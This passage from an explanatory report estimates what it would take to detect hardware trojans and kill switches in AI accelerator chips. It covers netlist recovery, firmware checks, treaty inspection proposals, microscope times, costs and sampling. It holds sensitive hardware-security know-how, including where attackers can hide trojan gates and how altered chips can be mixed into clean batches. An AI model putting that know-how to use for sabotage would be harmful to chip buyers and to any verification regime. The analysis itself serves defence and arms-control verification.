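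A tracking or shutdown function might not look like a trojan at all. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a chip could prove roughly where it is. Servers in known places send it messages and time its replies, which it signs with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

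200 × 10/2 = 1,000 km

from the server. Several servers together narrow down the area. Scher and Thiergart think this may work without new hardware, provided that nobody can extract the key. They also think a firmware update might be able to give existing AI chips an operating licence, so that a chip would stop working unless someone kept renewing it.

They propose these features for open use under a treaty, and their proposal is not evidence that the H20 has them. But an image of a chip that had them might reveal little. An inspector would see storage for a key, some counters and a connection to the rest of the server, all of which have legitimate uses.

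### Checking the designer's own files

If the supplier hands over its files, the inspector can check the design as well as the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, discuss what this requires when the designer is untrusted. It comes down to four checks:

1. The silicon matches the layout.
2. The layout matches the netlist, with no analogue additions such as the capacitor in A2.
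3. The netlist does what the source code describes.
4. The source code contains no backdoor.

The earlier imaging experiments covered only the first check. For the second and third, the inspector could rerun the design software and compare the results, but the software doesn't always produce the same layout twice. Baker and colleagues also cite an estimate that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

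The inspector can also try to prove that two versions of a circuit are equivalent. Suppose *f* is the function in the source code and *g* is the function of the corresponding gates. A program called a SAT solver looks for an input *x* such that

*f*(*x*) ⊕ *g*(*x*) = 1

where ⊕ means XOR, so the two outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits agree on every input. Unlike random testing, a solver that finishes the job will find even a single 64-bit value for which the circuit misbehaves. On a large circuit it may not finish in a useful time, so engineers have to break the problem into pieces.

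Equivalence doesn't help with the fourth check, because a backdoor in the source code will also be in the netlist. Reviewers can read the code, try to attack the design, or prove that it has certain properties, such as that no ordinary program can read a secret key. Baker and colleagues call such proofs labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, though they expect AI to help. A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to specify.

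Inspectors can reduce the work by checking only the most important part of the chip, such as the small security module that stores keys and controls how the chip starts up. They must then confirm that this module controls the rest of the chip, because Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy, an untampered module that the surrounding circuitry ignores.

Publishing the design doesn't completely solve the problem either. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two public encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone could read those standards, but a deliberately weak design choice can look like an ordinary one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that designers from rival states work together and justify each choice to one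 another, which would make a weakness much harder to insert unnoticed.

### Working out what the gates do

Without the supplier's files, the inspector has to recover the netlist from the chip and interpret it. The recovered netlist has no names, comments or module boundaries, and researchers call it a "sea of gates". In their survey of 187 papers, Karadağ and colleagues divide the analysis into four stages.

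Partitioning sorts the gates into groups. Gates in the same module tend to be close together and densely connected. Flip-flops that share a control wire, such as the one that resets them, probably store bits of the same number.

Module identification then works out what each group does, usually by comparing its structure or behaviour with a library of known circuits. The analyst also needs to know the order of the inputs, and the outputs each input affects can give clues to it. In an adder, the lowest bit of an input can affect every bit of the sum, while the highest can affect only the highest bit and the final carry. Once the analyst has a good guess, a solver can confirm it with the equivalence test above.

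Algorithmic recovery works out how the modules operate together over time. Much of a chip's control circuitry moves between a fixed set of states, depending on its inputs. A controller with 10 flip-flops has at most 2^10 = 1,024 states, so software can try them all and map the transitions. The map could expose a state that the controller reaches only after an unusual sequence of commands, a possible sign of a sequential trigger. With 64 flip-flops there are too many states to list, so analysts have to use solvers instead. Klix and others have combined several kinds of simulation to produce a Python program that reproduces a circuit's behaviour.

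The last stage is sensemaking, or deciding what the recovered algorithm is for. An AI processor needs a way to shut down if it overheats, so finding a shutdown circuit proves little. An analyst has to trace everything that can activate the circuit and judge whether each trigger is legitimate. Karadağ and colleagues found no automated method for this stage, only manual analysis by experts.

### Limits of the published methods

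Almost all the analysis methods assume an error-free netlist, but photographs of a real chip don't provide one. The 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues studied had 1.47 million cells. If each cell has about three connections, there are about 4.4 million to trace, and a recovery process that gets only one in 100,000 wrong makes about 44 mistakes. A wrong connection could hide a trojan or make a harmless circuit look suspicious. Karadağ and colleagues say that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip.

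Easy test circuits have made some methods look better than they are. In real designs, software merges logic across module boundaries to save space, which makes the groups that partitioning is meant to find less distinct. Feedback can also join the control and data circuitry into one large loop, although several methods rely on the control circuitry forming its own small loop.

Published work on recovering netlists mostly covers nodes from 180 nm to 28 nm. Only four papers cover chips with fin-shaped transistors, the type used in Nvidia's Hopper processors, and none covers the newer stacked-sheet transistors. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that no one can properly verify chips made at current nodes. That is a fair reading of the public research, but government laboratories and specialist companies do much of this work in private and may be well ahead of what has been published.

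Karadağ and colleagues also tested whether the published methods work as described. Of the 187 papers, 31 reported publicly available artifacts (software, images or other data). Two of these papers shared an artifact, which left 30 to examine. Two research assistants spent at least six hours on each artifact they could obtain and reproduced the key results of only seven papers.

| Stage | Number |
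|---|---|
| Papers surveyed | 187 |
| Separate artifacts | 30 |
| Artifacts at least partly available | 25 |
| Papers with testable results and working tools | 18 |
| Papers with key results reproduced | 7 |

Karadağ and colleagues emphasise that they reproduced only seven of the 187 papers, or 4 per cent. This figure is somewhat harsh, because most of the papers had published nothing to test. The team reproduced 39 per cent of the 18 papers they could test. The other attempts failed mainly because the original researchers had not released the necessary netlists, images or scoring tools, so the failures don't show that the results were wrong.

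Even so, a government that hires a contractor to analyse a suspect chip should be concerned because, as Karadağ and colleagues point out, an agency without access to the contractor's tools and data has to take the findings on trust. Only 10 per cent of papers with defence funding or affiliations released artifacts, and 7 per cent of those with industry affiliations, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. The survey also left out papers on detecting particular trojans, so it does not show how often an analyst would recognise a backdoor in a recovered netlist.

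### Backdoors in firmware

An inspector who understood every gate could still miss a backdoor in the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. A few lines of code could be enough to shut the chip down remotely. Ordinary images show the memory that stores the code but generally not its contents, and some firmware may be stored in a separate memory chip on the circuit board.

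Inspectors can't rely solely on a chip's own firmware checks. In a process called secure boot, each piece of firmware checks the next before running it, but nothing checks the first piece. If that piece is malicious, it can falsely report that the firmware is sound. Manufacturers often burn it permanently into memory on the chip, and Baker and colleagues say that inspectors may have to delayer that memory and read it directly.

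For the later pieces, the inspector can compare hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. But if the reference hash comes from a suspect designer, a match proves only that the chip is running the designer's firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest the two sides could calculate the reference hash together by simulating a clean start-up.

The designer can also normally approve firmware updates, so an update could add a backdoor after a chip passes inspection. Revoking the designer's signing key would prevent this, but it would also block security fixes unless someone else could approve them.

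An owner who operates the chips has other defences. For example, a Chinese data centre could block ordinary remote commands by disconnecting its H20s from outside networks. This would not stop a trojan set off by a timer or by a trigger hidden in data that the centre itself loads onto the chips.

### What treaty proposals ask inspectors to do

Researchers have studied chips from untrusted suppliers partly because governments may one day agree to limit how they develop AI. AI chips could record what they compute so that compliance can be checked, but each side would then depend on records from chips the other side had designed or altered. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal of this kind, warned that a state could tamper with the supply chain and disable or fake the records undetected. It left a full solution to others, but recommended open-source designs for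 the part of the chip used to verify the rest.

Scher and Thiergart call for international inspectors to first evaluate the chip's design for backdoors, then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match the design. A small group of experts from each country could do the work under strict security to protect the supplier's secrets.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, a 2024 paper on processors with protected areas for sensitive data, recommends combining destructive imaging with a "cut-and-choose" procedure, in which inspectors destroy some of the chips and use the others. This works only if the supplier can't predict which chips the inspectors will destroy.

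Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices are altered, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

They would allow inspectors to save money by imaging only some of the sampled chips in detail. That makes a big difference to the odds. If inspectors image one in ten of the sample, or one device in 10,000, the chance falls to

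1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10 per cent

At that rate, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of imaging an altered device only if about 30,000 had been altered. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a state that needs thousands of altered chips to train a forbidden AI system, but a poor one against theft of an AI model, which Aarne and Petrie say might take only one compromised device.

Aarne and Petrie focus mainly on a small security processor attached to each AI chip. For rivals who can't agree on a design, they propose using two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

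Under this arrangement, either side could build a kill switch into its processor by designing it to give a wrong answer on command, which would lock the device. Both sides would also need to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the processors' outputs.

### Would a supplier disclose its design?

Baker and colleagues give reasons why a supplier might agree to disclosure. It would make customers more confident in the product, and much of the leading AI chip companies' intellectual property has reportedly been stolen already, so they may have less to lose. A supplier could also limit disclosure to the security module.

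The arguments against disclosure are stronger for a chip like the H20. Its full design would be valuable to Nvidia's Chinese competitors, including Huawei, and could help attackers find accidental flaws. Disclosure would also be politically difficult, as Global Times reports that California has subpoenaed Nvidia over whether China obtained advanced chips or confidential information. Nvidia would therefore have good reason to refuse Chinese inspectors even if the H20 contained no backdoor, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of one.

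A treaty could more realistically require both sides to disclose the design of a small security processor made for inspection, while the AI processor's design stayed secret. If they couldn't agree on that, inspectors could use methods Baker and colleagues describe that don't rely on the chip's own records. They could monitor network traffic and power use with separate devices that both sides had checked, or rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

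## What inspecting a leading-edge AI accelerator would take

The largest of the four chips in the 2023 electron-microscope experiment had about 2 square millimetres of cells to check. An AI accelerator, a processor built to train and run AI models, has hundreds of times as much silicon and far smaller transistors. In a talk about the experiment, Puschner and colleagues called their approach scalable to large chips. Apparently nobody has published a trial on an accelerator, so outsiders can only test that claim by extrapolating from small chips. The resulting estimates are rough, and some vary more than a thousandfold depending on the microscope.

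### Inside the package

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, has one main die. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives its area as 814 mm² and its transistor count as more than 80 billion. This is about the largest area that a foundry's equipment can print in one exposure, so the next generation, Blackwell, joins two dies of about this size, as does its successor, Rubin. Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each Rubin die at around 800 mm².

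| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year on Nvidia's roadmap | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Transistors | over 80 billion | over 208 billion | 336 billion |
| Main dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total area of main dies | 814 mm² | over 1,600 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
| Process | TSMC 4N | TSMC 4NP | 3 nm |
| Memory stacks | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The package contains many smaller dies too. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin has separate dies for input and output, as well as its eight memory stacks. Each stack has 12 memory dies, normally on top of a base die that controls them:

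8 × (12 + 1) = 104 dies

An interposer, a layer of dense wiring, connects the main dies to each other and to the memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, Blackwell uses a TSMC version called CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the densest connections. Someone could tamper with any of these parts, and the memory usually comes from a different company than the processor. A full inspection therefore has to cover more than the two main dies, although they contain most of the logic.

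AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, is even harder to take apart. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes eight compute dies bonded on top of two larger dies, with 12 memory stacks around them and 320 billion transistors in all. The bonding joins the copper contacts of the upper and lower dies directly, so there is no solder for an analyst to melt. To examine both dies, the analyst would probably have to grind away one to reach the other, or use a second accelerator.

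### Photographing one layer

Puschner and colleagues' photographs of the 28 nm chip took about 36 hours for 0.962 mm². At that rate, photographing one layer of an 800 mm² die would take

(800/0.962) × 36 ≈ 30,000 hours

or 3.4 years on one microscope. Rubin's second die would double this. Nvidia's roadmap has a new or improved accelerator every year, so the chip would be about three generations old before the analysts had finished photographing one layer of one die.

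The rate is uncertain. The same team worked three times as fast on the 65 nm chip, which would lower the estimate to 10,000 hours, while their rate on the 40 nm chip would raise it to 40,000. Microscope settings make a much larger difference. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists scan times for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 mm. With images of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, the scan takes from eight minutes to almost 31 days, depending on the settings. At the same speeds, scanning 800 mm² would take from two days to 30 years. The fastest settings would show almost nothing useful on a modern chip, so a realistic scan would take much longer than two days.

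### Finer pixels and more layers

The 3.4-year estimate optimistically assumes that images good enough for a 28 nm chip would also be good enough for an accelerator. Suppose the die has 10 billion standard cells, or about one for every eight of Hopper's 80 billion transistors. That is a generous figure for Hopper, because many of its transistors are in memory arrays instead, but Rubin's denser dies could have more cells.

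Ten billion cells on 800 mm² is 12.5 million per square millimetre, about eight times the density of the 28 nm chip. To get the same number of pixels in each cell, the analyst would have to make each pixel an eighth of the area, and the scan would take eight times as long:

(36/1,467,851) × 10,000,000,000 ≈ 245,000 hours

or 28 years.

The estimates of 3.4 and 28 years cover only one layer, and checking the wiring as well means photographing the rest. The circuit block studied in *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node* (Patel, Baur and colleagues, 2021) had 24 layers: 11 of metal, 10 of vias, two of polysilicon (the material of the transistor gates) and one of active silicon. For 24 layers, the estimates rise to 82 and about 670 years, and an accelerator may well have more layers than that.

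Checking the doping would take even longer. Sugawara and colleagues' estimate, scaled up to 10 billion gates, is 23 years on one microscope for the simpler check and about 370 years for the full one. Nobody has shown that the estimate holds for much newer manufacturing processes.

### Microscopes with 91 beams

A hundred microscopes working at the 2023 rate could photograph a layer in 12.5 days. They can't all photograph one intact die at once, so the analysts would have to cut it up or give each microscope a different copy of the chip and a different region to photograph. Using many copies works if every chip has the same trojan, but it is a poor check if only a few chips are altered, because the analysts examine each region on only one chip.

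A better option is an electron microscope that scans with many beams at once, such as the ZEISS MultiSEM 706, which has 91. ZEISS says it can image a square centimetre in about three hours with 3.5 nm pixels. At that rate, each layer of an 800 mm² die would take about 24 hours.

| Extrapolated time for one 800 mm² die | One layer | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One beam, 2023 rate for 28 nm | 3.4 years | 82 years |
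| One beam, pixels half as wide | 14 years | 330 years |
| One beam, same pixels per cell as in 2023 | 28 years | 670 years |
| 100 single-beam microscopes, 2023 rate | 12.5 days | 10 months |
| 91 beams, 3.5 nm pixels | 24 hours | 24 days |
| 91 beams, 2 nm pixels | 3 days | 10 weeks |
| 91 beams, 1 nm pixels | 12 days | 10 months |

The times for 91 beams are based on the manufacturer's figure and leave out the work of exposing each layer. A square centimetre contains about 8.2 trillion pixels of that size, so each beam can spend only 0.12 microseconds on a pixel. Vashistha and colleagues used between 1 and 32 microseconds. ZEISS says that its efficient detectors keep noise very low, but if an inspector needed a full microsecond per pixel, the 24 hours would become eight days. The times for 2 nm and 1 nm pixels also depend on the instrument being able to produce useful images that fine.

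Even so, an inspection that would take years with one ordinary microscope could take days or weeks with a multi-beam one. The computing is manageable too. Puschner and colleagues' software took about four hours to process the 28 nm chip. At that rate, 10 billion cells would take 27,000 hours, or just over a day if 1,000 computers shared the work. The images of one layer would fill about 72 terabytes. Checking what the software flagged would then become the slowest step.

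### Millions of false alarms

On the 28 nm chip, the software wrongly flagged 360 of 1.47 million cells. The same rate on 10 billion cells gives

(360/1,467,851) × 10,000,000,000 ≈ 2.5 million flags

At a minute each, they would take 20 analysts a year. If Rubin's dies also average eight transistors per cell, each die has about 21 billion cells and would produce twice as many.

Better images or software could reduce this considerably. Dorschel and colleagues' newer method for replaced cells, combined with the 2023 method for added ones, would produce about 740,000 flags. The false-alarm rate Puschner and colleagues achieved on the 65 nm chip would produce only 105,000 flags, which one analyst could check in less than a year. But both rates come from older chips with larger cells.

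DARPA's TRUST program set a first-year limit of one false alarm per thousand unaltered transistors. That limit would allow 80 million false alarms on a Hopper die and 168 million on each Rubin die. At one minute per false alarm, 20 analysts would need more than 30 years to check the 80 million.

A second copy of the chip would help with dust, because dust rarely lands on the same cell twice. If every false alarm were random, the number of cells flagged on both copies would be

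(360/1,467,851)² × 10,000,000,000 ≈ 600

This is the best case, because some cells get flagged for how they look and would be flagged on both copies. If one flag in ten recurred, the analysts would still have about 245,000 to check. Requiring two flags also makes it easier to miss a real change. A method that catches 90 per cent of changes on each copy would catch only 81 per cent on both if its misses were unrelated. If the foundry altered only one of the two chips, the analysts would dismiss the trojan as dust. Cleaning and rephotographing the first die avoids this problem.

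Software could take over much of the checking. Steffen Becker suggests in the Ruhr University Bochum release that machine learning could probably find the changes that the 2023 team missed. But a program trained on images of one chip often does badly on another. Karadağ and colleagues explain that shapes and materials differ between nodes, and that brightness, contrast and noise vary with how analysts prepare and photograph the sample. Inspectors might therefore have to retrain their software for every generation of accelerator. Karadağ and colleagues also call fully automated recognition unrealistic, but that may be too pessimistic, since the two papers they cite for it date from 2018 and 2020.

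### The same die under X-rays

The 4 nm X-ray scan in Switzerland recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second. A slice of an 800 mm² die only 1 micrometre thick, which is less than the full stack of wiring, contains

(800 mm² × 1 µm)/(4 nm)³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁶ elements

At 14,000 per second, scanning it would take about 28,000 years. If the rebuilt Swiss Light Source delivers the full 40-fold increase in coherent X-rays, and the detectors and computers keep up, the time would fall to about 700 years.

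Coarser scans are either too slow or not detailed enough. The 2019 close view took 60 hours to image a region 40 micrometres wide at 18.9 nm resolution. At that rate, treating the region as a circle, the whole die would take about 4,400 years, or 110 years with a source 40 times as bright. The wide view from the same year would take 30 years for the whole die, or about nine months with the brighter source, but its 500 nm resolution is too coarse.

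X-rays are more practical for a small area. A 0.1 mm² block is 1/8,000 of the die, so imaging a 1-micrometre-thick slice of it at 4 nm would take three and a half years, or about a month with the brighter source.

### What it would cost

Universities can afford an ordinary laboratory electron microscope. Syracuse University's *Up Close and Unmatched* (2026) reports a $335,000 investment in a new ZEISS model, and Florida Tech's *NSF Grant to Fund New Scanning Electron Microscope* reports a grant of nearly $500,000 for one from JEOL. Anderson's *Electron Microscope Price, including Cost of 50 Different Models* puts new scanning electron microscopes at $70,000 to $1 million, and electron microscopes in general at up to $10 million. A 91-beam instrument presumably costs several million dollars.

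There seems to be no public price for a commercial check of a whole accelerator, so rental rates are the nearest guide. Texas A&M University's *Scanning Electron Microscopy* lists $95 an hour for the university's own staff and federal agencies and $423 for companies. For one layer of one die, the microscope time would cost:

- 30,000 hours: $2.8 million to $12.7 million
- 245,000 hours: $23 million to $104 million

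Sample preparation and the analysts' pay would be extra.

The accelerators themselves are cheap by comparison, at least when the inspector needs only one or two. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* links to a story in which the research firm Bernstein expects the price of a Vera Rubin rack to reach $9.1 million. A rack holds 72 Rubin processors, so the price per processor is at most

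$9,100,000/72 ≈ $126,000

and really less, because the rack also contains other processors, networking and cooling.

A government could afford these sums. If it bought 100,000 accelerators at this price, it would spend $12.6 billion, and a $100 million inspection would add less than 1 per cent. It is harder to say whether any laboratory could do the work well enough to justify the money.

### Which laboratories could do it?

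Published teardown research is far behind leading-edge accelerators. Of the 40 teardown papers in Karadağ and colleagues' survey that name a process node, only four cover fin-shaped transistors, the kind used in Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. None covers the stacked-sheet (gate-all-around) transistors in the MI455X's compute dies.

The actual gap may be somewhat smaller, because another 39 papers don't say which node they studied, and the survey left out technical reports and anything that had not passed peer review.

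There is good evidence that some laboratories can do more. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the layers of a 10 nm chip across its whole area. Most of the team work at Varioscale, which specialises in preparing chip samples, and one works at the defence contractor L3Harris. Their work drew on RAVEN, a project for the full analysis of 10 nm chips. RAVEN was funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

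They start from the back of the die and work towards the front:

1. A machine thins the silicon to less than 5 micrometres.
2. An electron microscope maps the doped wells by voltage contrast.
3. A reactive gas, xenon difluoride, removes the remaining silicon and stops at the insulating trenches between the transistors.
4. A beam of argon ions removes the chip one layer at a time, while water vapour helps different materials wear away at the same rate. Each material gives off ultraviolet light of a particular wavelength, which shows the operators when they have reached the next layer.
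5. A multi-beam ZEISS microscope photographs each layer.

The published pictures show individual vias and the lowest wires clearly enough to align one layer with the next, although features this small were hard to image with the microscope. Hopper's features are smaller, and Rubin's are smaller still, so imaging either chip would probably require higher resolution.

The gas in the third step also etches away the transistors' fins, so a change confined to the fins would disappear before anyone photographed the layer. Inspectors could still detect an added cell from its wiring, and the map of the wells could reveal some changes in doping.

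ZEISS advertises its multi-beam microscope for reverse engineering chips and detecting built-in backdoors, which suggests it expects customers for this work. But a laboratory that can strip and photograph a 10 nm chip may still be unable to find a few altered cells among billions. DiBattista and colleagues weren't looking for planted changes, so their work gives no detection rate. Government laboratories may have run such tests in secret, but outsiders can't know the results.

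### Inspecting only the critical parts

An inspector could avoid most of the work by imaging only the parts of the die where a trojan would do the most damage. Suppose the circuits that store keys, check firmware and control memory access fill 1 mm². With the same number of pixels per cell as in 2023, one ordinary microscope could photograph a layer of that block in about 13 days, or all 24 layers in ten months. At the 2023 rate, the software would raise about 3,100 false alarms in the block's transistor layer, and one analyst could check them in under two weeks. The multi-beam microscope could photograph each layer at 3.5 nm in a couple of minutes.

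Inspection is difficult because a trojan can sit outside the circuit it attacks. Trippel and colleagues divide the foundry attacker's work into three tasks: finding empty space for the extra gates, connecting the payload to a security-critical wire, and connecting the trigger to the payload. The gates can go wherever there is room, so if the nearest gap is 5 mm away, photographs of the transistors in the critical block might look normal.

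An attacker can move a trojan's gates but not its target, so the wire that does the damage still has to reach the target or at least pass close to it. An inspector should therefore photograph every wiring layer above the critical block and its surroundings, and look for connections that aren't in the layout. This takes longer than photographing only the transistors, but it is a much stronger check.

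An inspector concerned about secret keys could reasonably check a small area of the die, but one looking for a kill switch or other sabotage would have to check far more. Clock and reset signals run to nearly every part of a processor, so a trojan meant only to stop the chip could be connected almost anywhere. Accelerators also have other circuits worth attacking. Nvidia says Rubin has an engine that coordinates work across the chip, a controller that divides the processor between users, and protection for data in use.

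### Using the repeated compute units

Much of an accelerator consists of copies of the same circuit. Rubin has 224 working compute units, or 112 on each die if Nvidia divides them evenly, and the MI455X has 256. Checking only a few of them would save work, but it would require assuming that the rest are the same.

But the foundry prints each copy from its own part of the photomask, so an attacker can alter a single unit and leave the others alone. If the inspector photographs ten of Rubin's 224 units at random, the chance of missing the altered one is

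1 − 10/224 ≈ 96 per cent

One bad unit could be enough to corrupt a calculation or leak data passing through it.

The repeated units are more useful once the inspector has photographed all of them. Software can overlay the pictures and look for a unit that differs from the rest, which requires no layout file. This also reduces false alarms caused by the design itself. If a certain cell looks suspicious in all 112 units, an analyst has to check it against the layout once instead of 112 times, so a million such flags would shrink to about 9,000. Flags caused by dust would remain, because dust affects single units, as a trojan in one unit would.

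Comparing units with each other misses a trojan that the attacker put into every unit. To catch such a trojan, the inspector has to check at least one unit thoroughly against a trusted layout.

Repeated units might also be useful in electrical tests. Du and colleagues compared the current drawn by different parts of a chip. An accelerator has more than a hundred nearly identical units, so an inspector could run the same program on each in turn and compare their currents. However, many units usually share a power supply, so it would be difficult to measure one unit's current separately without sensors built into the chip.

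### How many accelerators to destroy

Comparing whole chips with one another, like comparing units, can miss a trojan. If the foundry altered every chip, they will all match. If it altered one in a hundred, two chips chosen at random will differ only about 2 per cent of the time, so although the comparison needs no layout file, it still needs a large sample.

A foundry that mixes a few altered chips into a clean batch doesn't have to keep track of them. Ashok and colleagues point out that an automatic trigger could later set them all off, wherever they are.

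If one accelerator in a hundred is altered, inspectors would have to tear down 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one, the same number as for any other chip. The table shows how many teardowns are needed for other proportions of altered accelerators in a large delivery. It also gives the cost, at $126,000 per accelerator, and the time one multi-beam microscope would take to photograph a single layer of both main dies at 3.5 nm.

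| Share of accelerators altered | Number to destroy | Cost of the accelerators | Extrapolated microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | $0.13 million | 2 days |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | $0.6 million | 10 days |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $3.7 million | 2 months |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $38 million | 1.6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $380 million | 16 years |

If the analysts have only a 50% chance of recognising each altered chip they examine, they need 598 chips instead of 299. No sample is large enough if the trojan looks exactly like the original circuit, because they will miss it in every chip.

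A small delivery requires a slightly smaller sample, but that sample is a much larger share of the order. If ten of 1,000 accelerators are altered, the inspector has to destroy about 260 of the 1,000 for the same 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered accelerator. This costs up to $33 million and leaves the buyer with about 740.
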